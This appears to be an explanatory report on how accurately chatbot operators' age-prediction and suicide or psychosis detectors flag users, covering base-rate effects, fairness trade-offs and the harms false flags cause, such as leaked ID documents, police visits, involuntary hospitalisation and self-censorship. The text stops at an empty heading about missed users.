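The usual remedy is a buffer. An online service can pass only people whose estimated age is well above 18, just as some shops ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification even though the legal age for buying alcohol is 18. The next table assumes that age estimates are off by 3.1 years on average, and that the errors follow a bell curve and are no more likely to be too high than too low.

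| Lowest estimate that passes | 15-year-olds who pass | 17-year-olds who pass | 20-year-olds who fail | 30-year-olds who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 22% | 40% | 30% | 0.1% |
| 21 | 6% | 15% | 60% | 1% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 2% | 90% | 10% |

Without a buffer, two in five 17-year-olds pass as adults. With a seven-year buffer, hardly any do, but nine in ten 20-year-olds fail and have to show a document. Real systems may do better with teenagers, because the 3.1-year error is an average over many ages, and the error also varies between demographic groups.

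A selfie check is therefore least useful to the adults most likely to need it. A 19-year-old whose habits resemble a minor's probably looks like one too, so the behavioural model and the selfie check may both misclassify the same person. For these users, an identity document is often the only reliable way to appeal.

A minor who passes the selfie check may be treated as an adult from then on, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on verified accounts. In the billion-user example, if one in ten of the 88 million flagged minors tried a selfie and one in five of those passed, about 1.8 million would move to the adult version, and the number of missed minors would rise from 12 million to almost 14 million. Requiring a document from everyone would stop most of these minors, but it would also shut out adults who have no document or who fear that a copy will leak.

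## Why does accuracy in a test not carry over to every group of users?

A published accuracy figure describes the messages or people in the test, and ordinary chatbot users differ from them. The target condition is usually far rarer among ordinary users. They also write many harmless messages that look alarming, and some groups do this much more than others.

### Tests in which half the examples are positive

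Developers often test suicide classifiers on sets in which about half of the examples are suicidal, which makes precision look far higher than it would be among real users. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a precision of 90% on such a set, but only 1.3% if 0.15% of users are planning suicide.

Developers balance their tests because random conversations contain very few positive examples. They collect text from places where such examples are common, usually r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts. *CautionSuicide* (2024) presents a detector for chatbot conversations that was 94.3% accurate on a collection of 117,301 "suicide" posts and 116,039 others. If it made both kinds of error at the same rate, about 2.4% of its flags would be right at a prevalence of 0.15%. Some researchers start with uneven data and balance it. *An ensemble deep learning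 technique for detecting suicidal ideation* (2021) describes a Spanish-language project in which 24% of the posts were suicidal, and the researchers kept only 500 of the rest so that the two classes would match in size.

To correct a published precision for a new prevalence, a reader needs the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) states that these two figures transfer between populations. However, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026), most evaluations of language models in psychology don't report sensitivity and specificity (one minus the false positive rate) at clinically meaningful thresholds.

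### Clear cases are easier than real conversations

Correcting for prevalence works only if the error rates stay the same outside the test, and they often change. Medical researchers call this a spectrum effect. A diagnostic test looks more accurate when researchers try it on very sick and very healthy people than when doctors use it on patients with confusing symptoms.

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a crisis filter made by Verily, a health technology company that funded the study and employed most of the researchers. Language models wrote 1,800 test messages, half about crises such as suicide, psychosis and abuse, and half about things like appointments, insurance and lab results. About 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger outright. Two clinicians labelled all 1,800 messages. The filter had a sensitivity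 of 99.0% and a specificity of 99.2%.

The researchers then tried it on 794 messages from a dataset published by the chipmaker NVIDIA, again with half about a crisis. Sensitivity barely changed, but the false positive rate rose from 0.8% to 14%. Nelson and colleagues calculated that if 0.5% of messages were about a crisis, 38% of flags would be right with the error rates from the first test and 3.4% with those from the second.

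Sensitivity can change just as much. OpenAI's moderation filter, which the researchers tested for comparison, caught 42% of the crisis messages in the first set and 88% in the second. Part of the gap arises because the first set included messages indicating psychosis. The filter wasn't designed to detect psychosis and caught only 21% of those messages.

A classifier can also score well by learning the wrong distinction. Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (*AI Psychosis*, 2026) trained one to measure delusion-related language, using 1,500 posts from forums about experiences such as paranoia and hearing voices, and 1,500 from forums about engineering, physics, home repair and cooking. Its precision was 94% and its recall 88%. Much of this could have come from recognising the topic, since few people discuss hearing voices on a cooking forum. When two people labelled 100 of the posts, their answers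 matched the forum-based labels only 80% of the time.

Shimgekar and colleagues used the classifier to follow changes during simulated conversations, which is less demanding than screening the public. If a company used it to screen users and 0.07% of them were psychotic, even a 2% false positive rate would make about 97% of its flags wrong.

Tests on real text in which suicide-related language is as rare as it naturally is are less common and more informative. Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, collected what teenagers typed on their phones, with their consent. Trained raters labelled 171,468 entries from 22 of them and found 749 related to suicide, or 0.44%. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, found 86% of these, but only 36% of its flags were right. A list of words and phrases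 written for teenagers also found 86%, and 57% of its flags were right.

*Beyond Simulations*, the Ash study by the app's maker, included a similar check. Clinicians who couldn't see the automated results read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found 6 that mentioned suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The language model the company uses as a judge had flagged all 6, along with 5 harmless ones.

| Text and detector | Positive examples | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flags that are right |
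|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated messages, Verily filter | 50% | 99% | 0.8% | 99% |
| NVIDIA's messages, Verily filter | 50% | 98% | 14% | 88% |
| Teenagers' phone text, GPT-4o mini | 0.44% | 86% | about 0.7% | 36% |
| Conversations with Ash, language model judge | 1% | 100% (6 of 6) | 0.8% | 55% |

The false positive rate is almost the same in the first, third and fourth rows, but the share of flags that are correct falls from 99% to 36%. Even the Ash result would be worse on a general chatbot, because people who use a therapy app mention self-harm more often than most. At a prevalence of 0.15% and the same error rates, about 15% of flags would be correct.

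The phone study also shows that a flag can be right about the topic when the writer is not in danger. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the word list had flagged in one group of teenagers and judged 53% of them to be related to suicide. Of those, about 14.5% sincerely expressed the writer's own current and active suicidal thoughts or behaviour, or roughly one flag in 13. Jokes and exaggeration made up about 20%, such as a teenager typing "kms" ("kill myself") after missing the bus. When Bloom and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to pick out the sincere, current, first-person entries from the flagged ones, it found 65% of them, and about two thirds of its picks were wrong. A newer or specially trained model might do better.

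The kind of text being graded can change which method works best. In *Beyond the Flag*, asking a language model to reason step by step made it worse at grading long, untidy Reddit posts and better at grading short statements written by clinicians. Every Reddit post in that test came from r/SuicideWatch, and the researchers deliberately collected extra examples of the rarer grades. They warn against using this mix of grades to predict how many alerts a real system would raise or how many would be correct.

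### When experts disagree about the right answer

The error rates above treat the human labels as correct, but experts sometimes disagree. In OpenAI's October 2025 post, clinicians agreed with each other 71–77% of the time about whether a chatbot's reply was desirable. Agreement about a user's condition may differ, because two psychiatrists can agree that someone is psychotic and still disagree about the best reply to him. OpenAI has published no comparable figure for deciding whether a user is suicidal or psychotic.

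If two raters make independent mistakes equally often on a yes-or-no question and agree 74% of the time, each is right about 85% of the time. Labels with that many errors would be useless for measuring a false positive rate of 0.1%. But most ordinary conversations, such as a request for a lasagne recipe, are much easier to judge. The disagreements are mostly about borderline conversations, which also cause most of a detector's mistakes.

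Researchers often report agreement between raters as kappa, which is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The two clinicians who labelled Verily's mostly explicit messages had a kappa of 0.99. In *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), people judged whether users in chatbot conversations appeared to believe something impossible or highly implausible, and their kappa was 0.53. A language model doing the same task had a precision of 67% and a recall of 80%, measured against the majority view of three raters. The majority may have been wrong about some of the messages counted as the model's errors.

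High agreement on a small sample is only modestly reassuring. In *Beyond the Flag*, three psychiatrists rated 20 posts and never differed by more than one grade of severity, but one of them labelled the other 496 alone. He had also written the grading rules and the language models' instructions, so a model could score well partly by following his particular approach.

Adding a language model as a rater doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a model that agrees with clinicians may also make the same mistakes. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) found that agreement on the safety of chatbots' replies was 0.76 with a model among the raters, within 0.01 of the figure for clinicians alone.

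When the condition is rare, a few wrong labels can make an excellent detector look poor. Suppose reviewers correctly identify all 150 people planning suicide among 100,000 users but also mislabel 100 harmless users as planning suicide. A perfect detector would flag only 150 of the 250 people labelled, so its measured sensitivity would be 60%.

### Which users are flagged wrongly more often?

Some groups of users may get more false flags because their messages resemble those a detector is meant to catch. A nurse might ask how much paracetamol is fatal, or a widower might write that he still hears his wife in the kitchen. A person writing in a second language may choose a blunter phrase than she intends, and an autistic man may describe a frightening thought so literally that it sounds like a plan. No company appears to have published its distress detector's error rate for clinicians, novelists,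 bereaved people, second-language writers, autistic adults or night workers, so a higher rate of false flags in any of these groups is conjecture, though there is some related evidence.

In the phone study, text was most likely to be flagged as suicide-related between midnight and 6 am. A detector that used the hour as evidence might be more accurate overall but wrongly flag more night-shift workers. OpenAI's age prediction uses the hours when someone is active, so unusual hours could also affect whether it treats an adult as a minor. Nobody outside OpenAI knows by how much.

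For autistic adults, the closest evidence comes from research on a widely used suicide questionnaire. In 2020 Sarah Cassidy and colleagues found signs that autistic adults interpret some of its questions differently from other adults. Since autistic adults also have a higher rate of suicidal thoughts, a detector that is less accurate for them could miss people in danger as well as flag people who are safe.

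There is little evidence on how accuracy varies by language because researchers have mostly studied the same few sources. *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* (Gil Arias, Blandón Andrade and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 25 studies and found that most used social media posts, mainly from Reddit and X, with little variety in language or culture. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared a model trained on Arabic calls with one trained on machine translations of the same calls into English. The English model found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and raised 6 false alarms among 42 other calls, while the Arabic model found 12 high-risk calls and raised 3 false alarms. With only 18 high-risk calls, one call changes sensitivity by more than five percentage points, so the test can't show which model is better.

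Even a well-measured difference in flag rates can be hard to interpret. The word list in the phone study flagged more text from girls, sexual and gender minorities, White teenagers and younger teenagers. Bloom and colleagues couldn't tell whether these groups wrote about suicide more often or the list made more mistakes on their text. To find out, someone would have to check flagged and unflagged text separately for each group.

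In 2021, Yates Coley and colleagues used data on almost 14 million visits to seven US health systems to compare, across racial groups, how well models predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit from health records. When they flagged the 10% of visits with the highest scores, one model caught 62% of the visits that were followed by a suicide among White patients, 28% among patients whose race was not recorded, and 10% among Black patients. The 10% is imprecise because only 65 visits by Black patients were followed by a suicide, but even the top of its margin of error was 23%. The model may have had too few examples of suicide among Black patients to learn from, or the records may describe their illnesses less completely.

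These results show that a model can look good overall and still fail a smaller group. White patients made up most of the data, so the average mostly reflected how well the models worked for them. The models used diagnoses and past treatment rather than conversations, so the results don't show that chatbots' detectors miss more Black users.

In the 2024 NIST test of face-based age estimation, errors were almost always larger for women than for men, and they varied with region of birth. Suppose the average error is 3.1 years in one group and 4 years in another. A service that passes only people estimated to be at least 25 will reject about 10% of 30-year-olds in the first group and 16% in the second.

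### Why equal error rates don't make flags equally reliable

Better data could reduce many of these differences, but one conflict would remain. Suppose a detector has 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate in each of two groups of a million people. In group A, 1% of people have the target condition, compared with 0.1% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 10,000 | 1,000 |
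| True flags | 9,000 | 900 |
| False flags | 990 | 999 |
| Flags that are right | 90% | 47% |

The detector has the same error rates in both groups, but a flag is much less reliable in group B. The operator could raise the threshold for group B alone so that 90% of its flags are right, as in group A. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, this lowers the false positive rate in group B to about 0.008% and sensitivity to 73%. The detector would then miss 27% of affected people in group B but only 10% in group A, and an unaffected person in group A would be about 12 times as likely to be flagged as one in group B.

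In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova described this conflict in a study of scores that US courts use to predict reoffending. Bayes' rule can be rearranged to give:

false positive rate = prevalence / (1 − prevalence) × (1 − positive predictive value) / positive predictive value × sensitivity

If a detector has the same positive predictive value and sensitivity in two groups with different prevalences, its false positive rates in those groups must differ, unless it never raises a false flag. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores. If a score is calibrated in both groups, the average score of affected people is the same in both, and the average score of unaffected people is also the same in both, then either the groups have the same prevalence or the score predicts perfectly.

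Different base rates make some differences in accuracy between groups unavoidable, but not all. In Coley's data, suicide followed 2.65 of every 10,000 visits by White patients and 0.56 of every 10,000 by Black patients. Even with equal error rates, flags for Black patients would be right only about a fifth as often. But the base rates did not make it inevitable that the model would catch 62% of cases among White patients and 10% among Black patients.

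### What a provider would have to measure and publish

Showing that a detector is reliable takes far larger samples than those in most published tests. To estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² people. Estimating a false positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points therefore takes about 384,000 users confirmed not to have the target condition.

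With 400 true cases, a researcher can estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about three percentage points. The 6 cases in the Ash sample are compatible with a sensitivity anywhere from 54% to 100%. At a prevalence of 0.15%, researchers would have to read about 267,000 randomly sampled user-weeks to find 400 cases, where a user-week is everything one user wrote in a week. At five minutes each, that would take 22,000 hours, or about 11 people working full time for a year. They would also read the private conversations of more than 266,000 people who weren't planning suicide.

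A company with a working detector can estimate its false positive rate with much less work by reviewing a random sample of flags. When a condition is rare, nearly all users are unaffected, so the false positive rate is roughly the share of users flagged multiplied by the share of flags that are wrong. Suppose a detector flags 0.235% of users, and reviewers check 1,000 random flags and find 425 wrong. The false positive rate is then about 0.1%, and the estimate is accurate to within about 7% of its value if the reviewers judge correctly. The work of reading 384,000 people's conversations therefore doesn't justify withholding this rate.

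Missed cases are harder to find. Reviewers can look mainly at users who scored just below the threshold, where misses are most likely, and then weight the results to represent all users. This will still leave out many missed cases with very low scores. For example, one user of the app Ash referred to self-harm in a private code of shapes and colours, and the app's safety classifier didn't flag messages written only in that code.

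A company needs a separate sample to measure accuracy in each group. Equally precise sensitivity estimates for ten languages would require about 400 true cases in each language. Companies also rarely know a user's race, occupation or disabilities. They could ask volunteers for this information, but people who agree to share their conversations may differ from those who don't.

A useful report would define what the system is meant to flag and specify whether the figures count messages, users or accounts. It would give the share of users flagged, the share of sampled flags that reviewers judged correct, and an estimate of the cases missed, each with a margin of error. It would also show how often the reviewers disagreed and break the results down by language, age and any other group large enough to measure.

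California's SB 243, which has applied to companion chatbots since January 2026, requires much less. *Beyond the Flag* summarises the law as requiring operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", and report to the state every year from July 2027. Operators must describe their protocols in the report and state how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous year, but they don't have to state how many were right.

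Suppose two companies each have 100,000 users who need a referral, and each reports 100,000 referrals to the state, one per person. The first could have referred 80,000 of the users who needed it and missed 20,000, while the second referred only 10,000 of them and missed 90,000. The next year's count could fall because fewer users were in distress or because a company had raised its threshold. If each company also had to check a random sample of its referrals and publish the share that were correct, the first would report about 80% and the second about 10%.

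## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged?

A wrongly flagged user might see a helpline number she doesn't need, or police officers might come to her door. The label can hurt her if she or other people start to think of her as ill. The intervention can also hurt her, for instance if she ends up spending a night in a psychiatric ward, and so can an alert that reveals something private to a parent or a stranger.

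No chatbot company appears to have published a follow-up of the people it flagged by mistake. Most of the evidence comes from schools that monitor students' computers, from older social media tools and from psychiatry.

### Unneeded banners and lost features

An unneeded helpline banner probably does little harm. A 2014 review of 13 studies by Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about them, which is some evidence against the worry that mentioning suicide could put the idea into someone's head. Those studies tested questions from researchers and clinicians, though, which aren't quite the same as a banner. A novelist who sees the banner every evening may stop reading it, and could then miss it if she needed help one day.

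Some systems first ask the user whether they have understood correctly. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school chatbot that responds to a worrying message by telling the student it is concerned and asking, "did I get that right?" If the student says no, a member of the company's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours to check. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot notifies school staff. A wrongly flagged student can therefore correct the mistake with one answer, but an adult still reads the chat.

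Nobody seems to have measured the harm of being moved to a different model or to the version of ChatGPT for minors. For most adults it is probably an irritation, but if each of the 45 million wrongly restricted adults in the earlier billion-user example spent ten minutes on an appeal, they would lose 7.5 million hours in total.

### Handing over a face or a document

An adult whom ChatGPT wrongly treats as a minor may have to submit a selfie or an identity document to get the full version back. The restriction ends once the check succeeds, but if someone steals the copy of the document, the theft can cause trouble for years.

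Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, has had a breach of this kind. Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) says that an intruder broke into a customer service contractor and may have exposed about 70,000 users' government ID photos, which the contractor used to review age-related appeals. At least some of these users were probably adults whom Discord had treated as too young, but the number is unknown because users who really are too young can also appeal. The Record quotes a spokesperson who said that other numbers in circulation were wrong and part of an attempt to extort money from Discord.

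In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 files from Persona, which checks ages for OpenAI, on the open internet (Gioino, 2026, *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*). The files contained code for the part of the software that users see. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said that this code was already on every user's device and that the company didn't consider the exposure a major vulnerability. There is no sign that anyone's documents leaked, so this is much weaker evidence of harm than the Discord breach.

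Deleting images quickly limits what a thief can take. Suppose one in ten of the 45 million wrongly restricted adults appealed over a year. If the checking company kept each image for seven days, it would hold images of about 87,000 people at any one time, somewhat more than were in the Discord breach. A thief who copied everything once would get only those images, but one who kept copying undetected for a year could get images of all 4.5 million people who appealed.

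In September 2026 a criminal service offered scans of more than 153 million driving licences, which the journalist Brian Krebs traced to the identity-checking company IDScan. The sellers claimed to have been taking new data continuously for over a year, according to Biometric Update's *More than 170M ID scans for sale on dark web*. IDScan confirmed a breach but was still investigating what the intruders had taken, according to Help Net Security's *IDScan confirms breach after 153 million driver’s licenses leak on dark web* (2026). Its clients include car rental firms, shops and cannabis dispensaries, and nothing connects the company to chatbots.

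Biometric Update argues that the breach shows the advantage of estimating age from a face, because it doesn't require a document. Such an estimate would help a wrongly flagged 45-year-old much more than a 19-year-old, who is close to the age limit.

### What school monitoring has found

The best measured precedent for distress detection is the software that thousands of US school districts use to monitor students' accounts and devices. Gaggle, one of the largest suppliers, covers about 6 million students in 1,500 districts, according to *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press. Gaggle's algorithm looks for signs of self-harm, violence and bullying in what students write and search for. It sends a screenshot of anything suspicious to the company's reviewers, who alert the school if they think the problem might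 be serious.

Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, analysed records from the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press and counted more than 1,200 Gaggle alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. One student said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

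| District | Period | Alerts | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 | Almost two-thirds judged non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | 1 year | Nearly 2,200 students flagged | No count of false alarms |
| Owasso, Oklahoma | 1 school year | Close to 1,000, including 281 for suicide | No count of false alarms |
| Polk County, Florida | 4 years | Nearly 500 | 72 involuntary hospitalisation cases |

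The Lawrence figure includes alerts about nudity and violence, so it isn't the positive predictive value for suicide risk. It also depends on the judgment of school officials, who might dismiss a student who hides her distress or worry about one who was joking. Gaggle has human reviewers, but UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* reports that 71% of school surveillance companies flag activity with AI and only 43% use human review teams.

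In a 2023 survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about one in five high-school students said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year. Explicit signs of suicidal planning are far rarer among ChatGPT's weekly users, so if a detector had the same error rates in both groups, a larger share of its flags would usually be wrong among the ChatGPT users.

The number of alerts per student varies widely between districts. In Vancouver, about 10% of students were the subject of at least one alert within a year. In Polk County, which has more than 100,000 students, the school safety programme received about one alert a year for every 800 students. Vancouver's rate was at least 80 times as high. Teenagers in the two places are unlikely to differ that much, so the gap probably comes mostly from differences in alert settings and in which alerts each district counted.

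Some school staff value even the false alarms. A counsellor in Vancouver told Bryan and Lurye that false alarms gave her a chance to meet students she didn't know. Officials in Lawrence say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025, claiming that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. The district has since replaced Gaggle with a similar product, and a jury trial is due in January 2027, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026).

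RAND, a research institute, examined these tools in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). It considered them one potentially useful way for schools to prevent suicide, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. But the researchers found little evidence of benefits or harms. They wrote in Time that no study had followed up flagged students to learn whether they were at risk, or looked for at-risk students the software had missed. They had interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others, but interviews can only show that a harm occurs, not how often.

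Companies' own figures can overstate the benefit of flagging. Gaggle once said it had saved 1,408 lives in a single year. According to Education Week (2021), it based this partly on reports from schools and partly on flagged content that contained a "clear and definitive" suicide plan. Most people who write down a plan don't go on to die by suicide, so counting every plan as a life saved makes the total far too high.

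### When an alert reveals something else

A mistaken suicide alert can still reveal private facts about a student. In Vancouver, Gaggle's screenshots potentially outed at least six students to school officials after the students wrote about being gay or transgender or about struggling with their gender. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a student being outed to an unsupportive family. The board voted in 2023 to stop using Gaggle. Bryan and Lurye's investigation shows that such cases happen, but nobody has counted them nationally.

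LGBTQ+ students would probably receive more alerts than their classmates even from a perfect detector, because they have higher rates of depression and suicidal thoughts. Some software has increased the difference by flagging LGBTQ+ identity itself. The RAND researchers cite a 2023 study in which monitoring programs flagged searches about the Gay Men's Chorus of Washington. *Hidden Harms* (2022), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, also concluded that LGBTQ+ students disproportionately face action as a result of monitoring.

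A family alert could be most dangerous for a teenager with an abusive parent. Suppose a girl writes that she wants to disappear because her stepfather hits her. If the system alerts him, he may punish her for talking, whether or not she was suicidal. There seem to be no figures on how often alerts reach an abusive parent. OpenAI leaves transcripts out of its messages to trusted contacts, but a short message can still prompt a controlling relative to demand to see the conversation.

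Samaritans Radar showed how alerts to acquaintances can go wrong. Samaritans, a British suicide prevention charity, launched it in October 2014. It emailed subscribers whenever someone they followed on Twitter posted a phrase such as "hate myself" or "tired of being alone". The people who posted had not agreed to this and didn't know who was receiving the emails. With only a few thousand subscriptions, it monitored more than 900,000 accounts.

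Most of what is known about Radar's errors comes from users, who found that jokes, song lyrics and sarcasm triggered it. Samaritans had admitted at launch that the app wasn't good at recognising jokes. But many critics worried more about the correct alerts, because a bully or stalker could subscribe and learn when a target was most vulnerable. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days and later closed it permanently.

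Flags also create records that can leak. The Vancouver district accidentally gave Bryan and Lurye's newsrooms access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents when they asked about its monitoring. Anyone with the links could read the documents without a password. A student whose short story triggered a false alarm therefore risked having strangers read the copy Gaggle had saved.

### Police visits and hospital stays

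The most serious harms come when police respond to a flag. In August 2023, police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl after the school monitoring software Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she had made to friends about killing Mexicans. According to her family's lawsuit, officers strip-searched her and kept her from her parents until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told the Associated Press that he wished the school had treated the joke as a teachable moment. The flag was for violence, not suicide, and the software was only partly to blame because state law required schools to report such threats immediately.

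False alarms about suicide can have similar results. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that almost half of US schoolchildren are monitored for suicide or self-harm. In one case the Times described, police in Missouri visited a 17-year-old's home over a poem she had written years earlier. The RAND researchers found that many schools automatically send suicide alerts to the police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff are available to check them, so a false flag can do much more damage then than on a school day.

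The best-known system for sending help to adults is Facebook's, which began scanning posts and live videos for signs of suicidal intent in 2017. Its reviewers can offer the user support or ask emergency services to visit. Facebook's engineers found that phrases such as "kill myself" were unreliable signs because people also use them to complain about homework. They retrained the software with posts that users had reported but reviewers had judged harmless.

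In November 2018 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in the previous year. He said these people needed help but didn't explain how anyone had confirmed it, and Facebook appears never to have published the share of visits that were mistaken. The same year, The New York Times reported on an Ohio woman whose post Facebook had reported to police. She said she wasn't thinking of killing herself, but police told her to go to hospital for an evaluation. She was wrongly flagged if she was telling the truth, which a police officer on a doorstep can't easily find out.

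A police welfare check can also end in violence. About a fifth of the people in the Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the US showed signs of mental illness. This figure doesn't show how dangerous a single check is, because nobody has a reliable count of these checks. The risk per check is probably very small, but a company that sent police to hundreds of thousands of people would have to take it seriously.

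Sending someone to hospital can also do harm. In Polk County, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts led to 72 cases (about one in seven) under the Baker Act, a Florida law that allows involuntary mental health evaluations. Some of those children may have been in danger, but no one has reported how many weren't. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told the Associated Press that many children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging.

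Stronger evidence on involuntary hospitalisation comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some doctors hospitalise people more readily than others and patients don't choose which doctor evaluates them. In 2025, Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy used these differences to study borderline cases, people whom one doctor would hospitalise and another would send home. For these people, hospitalisation nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. It also nearly doubled the chance of being charged with a violent crime.

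The comparison between doctors makes it unlikely that hospitalised patients did worse simply because they were more ill, the usual weakness of such studies. But the results come from one county and provide little evidence about people in obvious danger, whom every doctor would have hospitalised. They also cover only people who had already been brought in for evaluation. A doctor would usually send home a chatbot user with no mental health problem, but only after the police visit and the wait in an emergency department.

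In a 2024 study of almost 200,000 US veterans with suicidal thoughts or a recent attempt, Eric Ross and colleagues found that hospitalisation made almost no difference on average to later suicide attempts, though it seemed to help some patients and harm others. Together the two studies suggest that an operator can't assume that sending a wrongly flagged person to hospital is harmless.

These harms are still mostly a future risk for chatbot users, since as of February 2026 Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police.

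### The stigma of being labelled

Stigma could harm someone even if no intervention followed. Yang, Grivel and colleagues (2025), in *Parsing stigma's relationship with the psychosocial functioning of youth*, tried to separate the effect of being called at risk of psychosis from the effect of having symptoms. They questioned 113 people who knew they were at risk and whose average age was about 19. Each answered the same questions twice, once about their symptoms and once about being told they were at risk.

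The participants felt more shame about their symptoms than about the label (7.0 compared with 6.3, on a scale from 3 to 12), but they were more secretive about the label (2.7 out of 5, compared with 1.9 for symptoms). The study found nine significant links between stigma and problems such as low self-esteem or a poorer quality of life. Eight involved symptoms. In the ninth, people who reported more discrimination because of the label had lower self-esteem.

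This suggests that the label does less harm than the illness, but a wrongly flagged person may have the label without the illness. The participants had all sought help, and their symptoms were serious enough to qualify them for a specialist clinic. Yang and colleagues also questioned them only once, so low self-esteem may have made people notice more discrimination, rather than discrimination lowering their self-esteem.

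Because most people labelled at risk of psychosis never develop it, *A principle‐based framework for disclosing a psychosis risk diagnosis* treats whether to tell the patient as a separate ethical decision. A chatbot's flag usually carries less authority than a diagnosis, and the user may never learn of it. But the flag could do harm similar to that of a risk diagnosis if a parent received an alert and began to treat a healthy teenager as fragile.

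In 2016 Laura Frey and colleagues surveyed people with a history of suicidal behaviour. More than half said they had experienced stigma from close relatives, and more than half reported it from health workers outside mental health care. It is unclear how much stigma a wrongly flagged person would face if their relatives soon learned that the alert was a mistake.

### Do people say less when an alert may follow?

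Automated detection has to scan the conversations of everyone it covers, including people it never flags. Strangers then read some of those conversations during human review. In the earlier trusted-contact example, reviewers would read almost 80,000 wrongly flagged cases a week.

Users who know they may be flagged may become more careful about what they type. Zoe Reiland, a student in Oklahoma, told Bryan and Lurye that after she found out about Gaggle, she stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, even questions about her period. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. A counsellor in Vancouver said that Gaggle was good at catching suicide and self-harm, but that students found ways around it once they knew it was flagging them.

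In August 2025, OpenAI announced that it might refer threats against other people to the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes many users' angry reactions online, but these reactions don't show that anyone changed what they told ChatGPT.

The better evidence comes from outside computing, in a 2011 study by Christopher Warner and colleagues of US soldiers returning from Iraq. The soldiers had to complete a routine mental health screening under their own names, and about 1,700 of them also agreed to fill in an anonymous survey. Rates of depression, post-traumatic stress and suicidal thoughts were two to four times as high in the anonymous survey. Soldiers may have more to lose than most people, since an honest answer could affect their careers, but the difference is very large.

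When Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber (2020) asked 66 therapy clients why they had hidden suicidal thoughts, about 70% mentioned unwanted practical consequences, above all being sent to hospital. Nev Jones and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been hospitalised involuntarily. Most said it had damaged their trust, and some had become unwilling to tell anyone about suicidal feelings. Studies this small can't give a reliable rate, and people who agree to an interview may have had worse experiences than others.

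A modest amount of self-censorship could cause a detector to miss many more users. The detector in the earlier example finds 1.08 million of the 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning in a week. If fear of an alert led one in ten of these users to keep quiet, it would find 972,000 and miss 228,000, up from 120,000. Its measured sensitivity would still be 90%, because the test wouldn't count the users who kept quiet. People might also mistake the drop in flags for an improvement in users' mental health.

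No published experiment seems to have compared what people tell a chatbot when it might alert someone with what they tell it when it can't. The possibility of an alert might have little effect, because many users never read about such features or forget them. Some people who stopped confiding in a chatbot might confide in a friend instead, which could be better for them, but others might tell no one. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts and hid them from her therapist. Her case is consistent with the idea that people speak more freely when they expect no consequences, but a single case can't establish that this was her reason.

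Many people accept or want monitoring. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* cites research in which most parents, teachers and school administrators supported online surveillance to detect students at risk, while students' opinions were mixed. In *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk*, a study of a system that scanned social media data, high-school students and staff saw advantages but were put off by the handling of private messages. A student near Seattle who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to ask for help, knowing a staff member would read what they wrote.

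Parents' support is weak evidence about whether teenagers will keep talking, since the parents aren't the ones being watched. Trusted Contact avoids part of this problem because adults choose whether to use it. Someone who signs up has accepted that her sister may occasionally get an unnecessary message, and she may write more openly because she wants her sister to know. OpenAI says the feature has had "good adoption" but has given no numbers. An NPR reporter and her editor had never received a notice about it, and a colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either (NPR, 2026).

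## What happens to people the system misses?

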